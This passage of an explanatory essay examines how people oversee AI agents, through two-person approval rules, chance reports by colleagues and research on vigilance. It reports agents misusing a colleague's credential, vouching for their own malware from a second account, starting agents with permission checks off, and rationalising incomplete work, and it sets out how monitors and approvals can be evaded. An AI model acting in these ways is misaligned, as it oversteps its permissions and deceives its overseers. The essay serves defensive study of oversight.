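| Who had to check | What the procedure required | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the shelter | Two people enter together, shine a torch through a small window in each missile and read the label | Did not check properly; one witness saw nobody carrying a torch |
| Tow crew | Verify the contents before connecting the trailer | Connected it without verifying |
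| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the contents before accepting the load | Accepted it without verifying |
| B-52 crew | Check all 12 missiles | Checked one missile, on the harmless pylon |

The Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight* gives a slightly different account of the last check, drawing on details that the Washington Post obtained from anonymous officials. In this version, the officer examined all six harmless missiles, but in both versions nobody looked under the other wing.

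The Defense Science Board said the first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but the pylon was out of its shelter within 23 minutes of the door opening. The team member who took charge said he had seen nobody inspecting it, so he asked whether it was "good to go" and accepted a colleague's yes. He said he had told another man to do the inspection, but that man testified that he was new to the job and had only to open the doors. Several people were present, but at least one of them couldn't have done what the rule requires of a second person. Nobody asked why only the harmless pylon carried the two paper signs marking it as ready for the flight.

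One colleague, who worked in the shop that prepared the missiles, did raise the alarm. When a supervisor mentioned the pylon's number on the phone, she told him that pylon had not been through her shop. He looked at a schedule, couldn't find the pylon and rang the team, who told him he had the wrong schedule. Another schedule and a note on a whiteboard matched what the team said, so he let the move continue without ringing her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if he had rung. A controller then authorised the transport without opening the software that would have shown him the warheads.

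The pylon left its shelter at 9:12 a.m. The loaded bomber stood on the tarmac for about 15 hours without special guards, then flew to Barksdale, landing at 11:23 the next morning. At about 8:45 that evening, a transport crew arrived to collect the missiles, and a member of the crew noticed something unusual. Staff had secured the warheads by 10 p.m., more than 36 hours after the pylon left the shelter. The bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but they could have dropped them in an emergency.

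The people involved at Minot mistakenly believed the aircraft's missiles were harmless, and none of them had slipped past a colleague to reach a weapon. A second person offers little protection against a mistaken belief that both people share. Because of this belief, they also did not apply other safeguards, such as guarding the aircraft as a nuclear bomber.

The Defense Science Board found that the procedures had been eroding for years. To save time, tow crews connected trailers during the first check. The Air Force had dropped the signed handover for bomber weapons, in which each crew verified serial numbers. Some staff did not think "verify" meant physically looking at the contents. The Barksdale crew also had no warning of nuclear weapons, but they found them by following the procedure.

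An "approve" button on an agent's request has the same weakness as the word "verify", because a person can press it without looking at anything. One remedy, based on the signed handover, could be to make the second person enter a detail found only in the server's records before approving, such as the account the agent used or the number of files it will delete.

### Can a second person make things worse?

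In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra protection can backfire and described three ways in which more guards might fail to make nuclear sites safer. A new guard might be an insider who can defeat the other defences. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards together. Guards may shirk because others are on duty, and managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

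The Minot incident shows traces of all three. One faulty schedule misled several groups. Raaberg found that everyone in the scheduling process assumed the others were doing their jobs. The tow crews habitually started before the first check had finished, a risk that may have seemed acceptable because more checks were to follow. But Minot is also evidence for redundancy, because a fifth check, at Barksdale, found the warheads after the first four had failed.

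Sagan showed that more protection *may* reduce security, not that it usually does. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 10% of harmful actions, and adding a second makes both careless, so that each misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action only 4% of the time, so the pair is still better. Each reviewer's miss rate would have to rise above about 32% before the pair did worse than one careful person. If the two mostly miss the same actions, a much smaller rise would be enough. The danger is real, since newer nurses in the 2026 hospital simulation caught fewer errors in pairs than alone, but experienced nurses caught more.

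The insider argument also depends on what each person can do alone. If guards can open the vault alone, each new guard adds a possible thief. A two-person rule prevents any guard from opening it alone. The table assumes, for illustration, that 1 employee in 100 would steal something valuable and that each employee's willingness to steal is independent of the others'.

| Employees with access | Chance that at least one is a thief | Chance that at least two are thieves |
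|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |

The middle column gives the risk of theft when one person can act alone, and the last column gives the risk when it takes two willing thieves. The two-person rule cuts the risk substantially at every group size, but the risk still grows with the number of people who have access.

However, a thief may not need an accomplice if a careless colleague approves the request without reading it. Suppose each of 20 possible approvers has a 5% chance of doing this. A requester who can try them one after another has a 64% chance of finding one who does. If the system picks the approver and a refusal is final, the chance stays at 5%. Companies should therefore not let people or agents choose who approves their requests.

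### The National Security Agency after Snowden

In June 2013, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as one, copied a large number of the agency's secret files. Administrators are hard to supervise because their job gives them wide access.

There is little public evidence on how well the NSA's two-person rule has worked. A 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had introduced two-person controls for entering data centres and machine rooms, but had not consistently secured the server racks inside. The agency also had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully introduced technology to monitor them. The audit does not establish whether the rule has prevented any thefts, but it does show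 that even a secretive agency with a strong motive was slow to put such controls in place.

### When both people gain from breaking the rules

Banks and governments use the two-person rule, which they call the four-eyes principle, to prevent corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested it with a bribery game in which participants playing officials could accept money in return for a decision that harmed others. Officials either decided alone or exchanged messages with a second official and decided together. The pairs behaved more corruptly than the individuals. Their messages suggest this was because arguments about profit tended to outweigh concern for the people who would be harmed.

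Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, found something similar with dice. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second participant saw the report, then rolled another die in private and reported the result. Both earned money if the reports matched, and higher numbers paid more. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match in about 82% of rounds. People working alone on a comparable task lied less. Pairs also lied less when only one member gained from a match.

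Neither experiment closely resembles a workplace. The sums were small, nobody risked losing a job, and no rule obliged one participant to report the other. A nuclear team has that duty and can face serious penalties for neglecting it. Still, the experiments show that the two-person rule depends on the second person not profiting from approving.

That condition often fails in software teams. If an agent has produced a feature that two developers need by Friday, both benefit from approving it. Even honest developers may then decide that an odd change to the permissions is probably fine. For the riskiest actions, a company could choose an approver from outside the project, such as someone who maintains the affected system and would have to repair it.

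### Two-person rules for AI

Anthropic applies a two-person rule to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. A second employee must approve each request for access to the weights and some other sensitive resources. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that a large theft would take longer and be easier to detect.

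Anthropic's protections are meant to stop most criminals and unsophisticated insiders. They don't cover "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The approval rule may still hinder such a person. Anthropic publishes no figures on how often the second employee refuses approval.

Other companies have applied the idea to changes that agents make. When GitHub, which hosts software projects, released a coding agent in May 2025, it did not let the developer who assigned a task give the required approval for the result, so in projects that require approval, a second person has to review the agent's work. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December 2025. Amazon blamed misconfigured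 access controls rather than the AI, but after the interruption it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

The EU AI Act will require checks by two people in one narrow case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. Natural persons are human beings, so neither a company nor an AI agent can be one of the two. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it considers two checks disproportionate.

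The Act's explanatory text allows the person operating the system to be one of the two required checkers, and "separately" does not clearly prevent the second person from seeing the first one's answer. If they did see it, the check would be primed, like most of those in the Sydney hospital. The rule is not yet in force. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, with the earlier date applying to biometric identification. Article 14(5) does not cover most office agents.

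### Can an agent be one of the two?

There is a reasonable case for letting an agent be the second approver, because in Anthropic's experiment auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. An automated monitor may therefore be better than many people at recognising a wrong step, which is half of what the nuclear rule requires.

A two-person rule also depends on neither person controlling the other. A developer who dislikes a reviewing agent's answer can reword the request, add reassuring context or run the review again, whereas a human colleague would question the repeated requests. If the agent wrongly approves a harmful change 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one approval.

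A two-person rule is more likely to fail when one agent approves another's actions. If both run on the same model, they are likely to share its blind spots, and an instruction planted in a file may hijack both agents that read it. Using different models helps only partly. In *CoworkerBench*, all five models that read the record of the unapproved email to an advertiser found nothing wrong.

For these reasons, a monitoring agent should not count as one of the two approvers. It can have a veto instead, so that an action needs approval from two people and no objection from the agent. The veto can stop a harmful action that both people mistakenly approved.

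Two-person approval is worth the extra time for a small number of actions that are hard to undo or that weaken other safeguards, such as deleting production data, releasing model weights or widening an agent's own permissions. For routine changes, it may well waste people's time, and two bored reviewers may well be worse than one attentive person with a good monitor. A company can sensibly choose one reviewer and a monitor for those changes, but it should call this approval by one person so that nobody assumes a second person has checked them.

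The company also has to decide who counts as the first person when an agent did the work. The best candidate is whoever gave the agent its task, because that person chose the goal and usually wants the result. A colleague then has to give the second approval. If the agent started the work without being asked, two people still have to approve it.

### Making sure that two accounts are two people

Approval software can check which accounts proposed and approved a change, but not who was using them. In the tests by Lim and Neo, an agent used a colleague's credential to open a pull request in her name. If that credential had also allowed her to approve changes, the agent could have proposed a change from one account and approved it from the other, and the record would have shown that two employees agreed. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test did something similar when it vouched for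 its own malware from a second account.

A rule that requires two passwords stops working once one person knows both. According to a memo that the NSA sent to Congress in 2014, a civilian employee typed his password at Snowden's terminal, and Snowden captured it and used it to reach files that his own account could not open. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

A physical security key makes impersonation harder, because an agent can't copy it from a file. Anthropic requires such keys when employees log in, and makes people with privileged cloud access authenticate again every hour. But an agent running on an employee's computer may be able to act inside a session the employee has already opened, and it could take hundreds of actions in an hour. For a two-person approval, each person should have to touch their key for that specific request, preferably on a device the agent can't control.

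The approval should also apply only to the exact change both people saw. Otherwise, an agent could get two people to approve a harmless script and then edit it before running it.

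## Do colleagues notice and report misconduct they were not asked to look for?

Approval rules cover only the actions that somebody anticipated. An agent's other misconduct may go undetected unless a person happens to see it, finds it odd and reports it. Employers have long relied on the same kind of chance to catch dishonest staff.

### Tips about fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about workplace frauds they have investigated. The surveys have consistently found that tips expose more cases than any other method, well ahead of internal audit, and that around half of the tips come from employees. Automated monitoring exposes a small share of cases. A typical fraud goes on for a year or more before anyone discovers it.

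The survey is good evidence that colleagues notice things that formal checks miss, but it doesn't show how likely they are to notice a given fraud, because it covers only frauds that somebody found. For example, if 1,000 employees were stealing from their employers and 200 were caught, 90 of them through tips, then tips would account for 45% of detected frauds but would expose only 9% of all frauds. The small share of frauds detected by automated monitoring could mean that the software is poor, that few of the employers used it, or that it blocked many thefts before they became cases.

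The long delay is more informative about chance observation. A fraud usually involves repeated acts, such as a false invoice every month, so colleagues get many chances to notice it, whereas an agent can delete a database on its first attempt.

### Warning signs before sabotage

In 2005, the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of insiders who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Most of them had worried people at work beforehand, for example by arguing with colleagues or performing badly. Many were angry about a dismissal or a dispute. People around them had therefore noticed that a colleague was troubled, but not that he or she was attacking a computer.

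Hindsight makes such signs look more useful than they are. The study started with known saboteurs and looked backwards, so it can't show how many employees argue and sulk but never damage anything. As with approval prompts, the base rate matters. If 1 resentful employee in 500 turns to sabotage, a manager who reports every such employee will be wrong 499 times out of 500. The study also left out would-be saboteurs whom colleagues stopped in time, so it can't show how often a warning works.

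Even people who are fairly sure of what they saw may keep quiet because they like the person, fear revenge or doubt that anyone will act. The studies of hospitals, nuclear sites and cockpits found a milder form of this reluctance among people whose job was to speak up. Someone with no duty to check has even less reason to start an awkward conversation.

### A login that took half a second too long

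The best-known recent example of chance detection in software involved a human attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. They gradually gained its overworked maintainer's trust and the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024, they published two versions containing a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker take control of many of the world's servers.

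Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the database's performance on a test version of Linux, not reviewing xz. He wanted little else running on the machine, but noticed that remote logins were using more processing power than they should and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the extra work to a component of xz, remembered an odd error message from some tests a few weeks earlier, and kept investigating until he found the backdoor. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the bad versions had reached most of the Linux systems that companies rely on.

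Freund needed a good deal of luck to find the backdoor. He happened to be running a test version that already included it, he was doing one of the few kinds of work in which a half-second delay matters, and the attacker's code was slow enough to notice. But many people could have had the same luck and found nothing. Freund also knew how long a login should take, had the tools to see where the time went, and was stubborn enough to pursue a delay that most engineers would have blamed on an update.

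He also had nothing to lose by speaking up. He did not work with Jia Tan, and his evidence was code that anyone could inspect. Sinan Can Demir, the student who spotted the malware from the UK AI Security Institute's test, was in much the same position. Both cases became famous because the outsider succeeded, and nobody can list the times an engineer noticed a slow login and ignored it.

### What AI developers expect of their staff

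AI developers also count on employees to notice strange behaviour during ordinary work. In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called everyday use by staff "one of the main ways" it would detect attempts at sabotage. Staff used a new model more cautiously in its first few days, when they were also most likely to use the feedback buttons and chat channels.

The company also set a minimum number of observers. It would have to reconsider its conclusions if it deployed a model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of the model's behaviour. Having enough people who could see something does little to guarantee that one of them will look, but it does address the first step in the sequence, exposure to the evidence.

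By the following spring, an automated system had become Anthropic's main form of monitoring after the fact, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still considered staff an important further layer because they did not blindly trust the model, knew its usual mistakes and had to deal with the damage those mistakes caused. The company's August report kept the same arrangement, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary on that report.

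Staff reports should work better against misbehaviour that occurs many times than against isolated incidents. Anthropic argued in its February report that if a harmful idea spread to hundreds of copies of a model over a few days, at least one employee would probably come across it. If each incident independently has a chance *r* of producing a report, the chance of at least one report from *n* incidents is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, which rises with *n*. The table uses the illustrative 6% from the five-step sequence at the start for *r*.

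| Number of similar incidents | Chance that staff report at least one and someone responds in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 50 | 95% |

Even unreliable observers will therefore probably detect repeated misconduct, but they offer little protection against a single act. The incidents are also unlikely to be fully independent, because if the first employee takes the behaviour for a harmless quirk, the next forty-nine may well do the same.

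METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the argument about spreading for Anthropic's own offices but not for outside customers. Anthropic had said that it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in customers' use of its models and relied on users and researchers to report problems voluntarily. A customer who sees one odd session cannot tell whether many others have seen the same thing.

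### How far anyone has tested these reports

By February, Anthropic had made only a modest effort to test staff reports and had not evaluated how staff follow them up. Staff who learn of strange behaviour decide how much effort to spend on it, and they are less likely to investigate a failure that is rare and has no clear path to catastrophe. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but the first sign of a serious problem may well be rare and look harmless, as the agents' message board did to OpenAI's on-call staff. In April, Anthropic said it still had not evaluated these follow-up investigations, which it expected to catch blatant misbehaviour but perhaps not subtler cases without clear evidence.

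METR, an outside reviewer, advised Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a statement such as "we found nothing concerning" would be stronger evidence. It also suggested testing automated monitors on incidents that people had identified. In its 2026 review, METR recommended deliberately trying to defeat several of Anthropic's review processes, such as the monitoring of Claude Code, the scanning of training tasks and the review of code changes. Neither review tested how often employees report what they see.

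The April update contains some clues about what people and software each miss. Anthropic ran its monitor on seven records of reckless or insecure behaviour, a type of incident that had often been discovered by other means, and the version then in use flagged five. The monitoring system also failed to surface two incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage had flagged both, but a later filter focused on more catastrophic risks probably dropped them. The system did find several instances of dishonesty by the model that nobody had otherwise detected.

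These numbers are far too small to give a catch rate for either, but they fit a pattern in the earlier incidents, where people notice damage more readily than deceit. An engineer whose job has vanished will want to know why, but a false sentence in a summary doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another case from Anthropic's report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had read confidential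 files instead, there might have been nothing for anyone to notice.

### What silence is worth

Risk reports often treat the absence of complaints as reassuring. In 2025, Anthropic expected to hear from affected users about a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents, even where it did not monitor. METR agreed in March 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

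Later events weaken this kind of argument. Anthropic discovered only in August that an early version of the same model had carried out a break-in in January. This happened in a test rather than in public use, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but it shows that a developer and its reviewers can have nothing to report because they missed a serious incident. Victims may miss incidents too, as did the two organisations that had not noticed Claude's attacks. thezvi makes the same objection to the August report, asking whether a company that overlooked its test agents' unintended internet access would notice a model going wrong.

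A lack of reports is stronger evidence that nothing went wrong when staff are more likely to report misconduct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has seriously misbehaved in the past month, and that staff never raise false alarms. If they would report serious misbehavior 90% of the time, a month without reports lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would report it only 6% of the time, a month without reports lowers it only to 9.5%. A company that hasn't measured its reporting rate can't tell how much a month without reports should reassure it.

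An organization could measure how often colleagues notice and report misconduct by planting harmless but clearly improper actions in ordinary sessions, without warning staff, and counting the reports. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers did something similar for approval prompts. A test of chance observation would have to include people who were not working with the agent, such as the owner of a borrowed account.

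### What a colleague can see

A dishonest employee and a misbehaving agent leave different clues.

| Possible clue | Human wrongdoer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Colleagues may know about debts or a grievance | Overreach usually serves the assigned task, so no separate motive shows |
| Manner | May become evasive or hostile | Often stays polite, confident and ready with an explanation |
| Working pattern | Odd hours or unusual access can stand out | Works at any hour and may use many systems in an ordinary task |
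| Written record | Often sparse | Reasoning text, a list of actions and system logs |
| Repetition | One person acts at human speed | Many copies can make the same mistake on the same day |

People who work with AI agents lack most of the personal clues that worried people before the acts of sabotage in the 2005 study, but they have a much fuller record to check. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when its models had carried out complex misaligned actions, the evidence had generally included some mix of the models' written reasoning, their choice of actions and traces in system logs. A person can search all of this afterwards, but can't search a human colleague's private thoughts.

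The reasoning text is the least dependable part of the record. METR argued that a model might learn to pursue a forbidden goal without writing about it, especially if its training had penalised suspicious reasoning. Reasoning that looks honest can also mislead a reader. In its 2026 review, METR observed that Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to rationalise accepting incomplete work, describing a problem as "directionally correct" or unlikely to affect the main function. A busy colleague could easily take such a phrase to mean that the agent had considered and resolved the problem.

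People who know a system well can still spot things that no one has defined as a warning sign, as Freund did. thezvi suggests that automated monitors should also flag actions whose purpose they can't explain, as well as those that match a list of known dangers. For people, the harder part is getting the evidence in front of someone who would find it strange. A 2025 Anthropic proposal would help with this by regularly showing technical employees and their managers how much AI was used under each person's account, along with samples of that use. In the borrowed-credential case, this would have given the colleague a chance to see work she had never asked for, even if she had muted the project's notifications.

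### Which reasons for silence disappear

Reporting an agent should be easier than reporting a person. An agent has no career or family that a report could harm, and the employee won't have to face a resentful colleague afterward, even if the suspicion was wrong. An employee can press a thumbs-down button on weak evidence without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Companies can take advantage of this by asking for reports of anything odd, not only clear misconduct.

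People are also unsure whether what they saw an agent do was misconduct, and may be less sure than they would be with a human colleague. Someone who sees an agent change a setting often doesn't know what its user asked for, and may assume that the user approved the change. Finding out takes time, and sometimes it isn't clear whose agent it is.

An agent is also usually acting on someone's instructions, so reporting it may expose that person's mistake. A report that an agent deleted the wrong files may reveal that a colleague, or the person reporting, switched off its permission checks. The employee in Anthropic's August case had given an agent a broad task on a sensitive system, and anyone in that position might hesitate to draw attention to the result. A company that wants to hear about such cases has to make it safe to admit a careless instruction, as with any other honest mistake.

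Employees can also face pressure from their employer. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for its system card, a document describing the model and its test results, it asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. According to METR, three at first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. After the company followed up, all five changed their answers, and the February risk report repeated the final result of 0 out of 16. METR thought the follow-up could have put pressure on them, though it may only have cleared up a misunderstanding. The survey was about the model's abilities rather than its conduct, but employees who know that a model's release depends on their answers may feel a similar pressure when deciding whether an odd action is worth reporting.

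An agent can also interfere with a report in ways that most human suspects can't. It may be able to read or alter messages in the chat channel where staff discuss the problem. Anthropic considered this in April and thought serious tampering would probably be discovered, because the people who investigate incidents talk at least partly in person and could switch to another messaging service. That protection depends on investigators still having colleagues to talk to who know the system well enough to doubt what is on the screen.

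## Why do people stop checking an agent that is usually right?

Someone who supervises a reliable agent may see hundreds of harmless actions for every bad one. Psychologists have studied this situation in radar operators, pilots and baggage screeners, and found three reasons why people miss rare problems: they check a dependable machine less when they have other work to do, they demand stronger evidence before reporting something rare, and their attention declines over time. Any of these could have contributed to the drop in catch rate during the long sessions of Anthropic's experiment.

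### Busy with something else

Automation complacency is people's tendency to check an automated system less because it is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

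The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four fifths for people with the varying routine. But when people only had to monitor the routine, they detected failures very well, however reliable it was.

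Complacency therefore depended on having competing work, as people who use an agent to save time normally do. A developer could avoid it by only watching the agent, but then there would be little point in using one. A steady routine also seems to have made people complacent, even when the routine was not especially good.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, in which people follow a faulty recommendation or do nothing because the system raised no alarm. This bias affected teams as well as individuals. Emailing staff a reminder to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help much.

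### A higher threshold for rare events

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% of the pictures did, and 30% when 1% did.

This could happen because people become worse at telling a tool from the clutter, or because they tell them apart as well as before but need more evidence before they answer "yes". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for answering "yes" by a large amount, about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from clutter did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts,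 which suggests publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

Raising the threshold can be a sensible response to rarity. Imagine a reviewer who gives every action by an agent a suspicion score. The scores of harmless actions average 0 and those of harmful actions average 3, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer flags any action that scores above a threshold *t*. If *b* is the base rate, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, the threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is

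*t* = 1.5 + ⅓ ln[(*F*/*M*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*].

The table gives the results when a false alarm and a miss cost the same.

| Harmful actions | Best threshold | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 93% | 668 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 49% | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 6% | Fewer than 1 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but catches 93% of harmful actions in the first and 6% in the last. Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is unrealistic for an agent that can delete a database. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the best threshold for the rarest case falls back to 1.5 and the reviewer again catches 93%. But she also has to investigate about 670 harmless actions for every harmful one. In the rarest case, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would misbehave about once every 50 working days, and she would raise about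 13 false alarms on each of those days.

The volunteers in the 2005 experiment raised their thresholds less than this and still found 70% of the tools at 1% prevalence. People do much worse with rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed searches by players of an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Misbehaviour in 1 of 10,000 actions would be at least ten times rarer than most targets in these laboratory studies.

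Professionals are affected too. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Approving an agent's command requires comparing it with what the user asked for. That is closer to checking identity cards, where the checker compares a face with a photograph, than to searching a picture for a tumour. *You shall not pass* found evidence of the same shift in identity checks. When fake cards were rare, people seemed to need less evidence to accept that two faces matched, and they were relatively confident when they accepted a fake.

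Some of these misses are made in haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and can often correct the mistake if they have the chance. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) points out that a chance to correct the answer did not help in more difficult searches. Letting developers cancel an approval within a few seconds would help if they had clicked by mistake, but not if they had read the command and thought it was fine.

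Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people learned after each picture whether they were right, apparently because nearly all the feedback confirmed that targets were rare. A developer may likewise grow more confident that harmful commands are rare each time an approved command causes no visible trouble, even if that command did harm that nobody has noticed yet.

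### Attention over time

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. In his clock test, volunteers watched a pointer move step by step around a blank dial for two hours and responded whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

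Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines, according to Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the leading theory is that monitoring is hard work and gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. The main rival theory is that people get bored and their minds wander. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that the prospect of payment can lessen the decline. This fits the boredom theory well, although tired people may also try harder for money.

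The dispute matters for planning a supervisor's day. If supervisors' attention runs out, they need rest, but if they are bored, a more varied task might work just as well. Boredom may also help explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on searches in which targets appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

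Mackworth's test is more like watching an agent's log scroll past than answering approval prompts. The pointer's jump in his test was over in an instant, but a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between radar-style tasks and X-ray images, which stay visible until the viewer moves on. A developer who loses concentration for a minute can still read the prompt properly afterwards, but has to choose to do so.

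### Lapses with AI agents

In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one regular AI user described checking the system's work at first and then letting it get on with the task "once I know it is doing a good job". Another became careful again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

Their experiment suggests that this renewed care may largely fade after one correct task. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure. The difference might therefore shrink in a larger study.

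Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code, but time spent is still a better clue than stated confidence to whether someone caught the defect.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now design agents wears down, over time, the abilities that supervision requires. The user has to pursue a goal, follow a long stream of actions and judge whether each is safe, usually faster than anyone can read. People cope by approving quickly and relying on shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described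 this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared to take over as the machine gets better.

Training could make this worse. Developers use people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve. A model might also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as hypothetical.

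They answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

Others argue that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that explanations can be wrong or can sway the reader, and that no screen design cures fatigue. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the agent asked to send an auditor a harmless-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices, although the user had allowed it to send only summary totals.

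| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

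Showing reviewers better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, though the last part of that drop, between the log and the stated effect, might be due to chance. Reviewers with the best display still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, took twice as long as those with the short description and reported a much heavier workload. They also made only 12 decisions each and knew to expect trouble. The experiment therefore does not answer the question Mitchell and colleagues raise, which is whether reviewers would still read all that evidence after a month of harmless requests.

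The third view is that well-aligned agents will make human supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training agents on human preferences relies on the judgement of the same tired people.

The argument about attention is well supported, but the claim about lasting damage is less so. Much of the evidence for it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from people's own accounts. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents were no worse at finding defects than infrequent users. But the study was small and its participants differed in many ways, so it can't rule out a gradual loss of skill. A stronger test would follow the same supervisors for months and measure what they catch.

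Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose make sense even if the damage is temporary. Reviewers could record their own answer before seeing the agent's, take turns at supervision, and regularly do the underlying task without AI.

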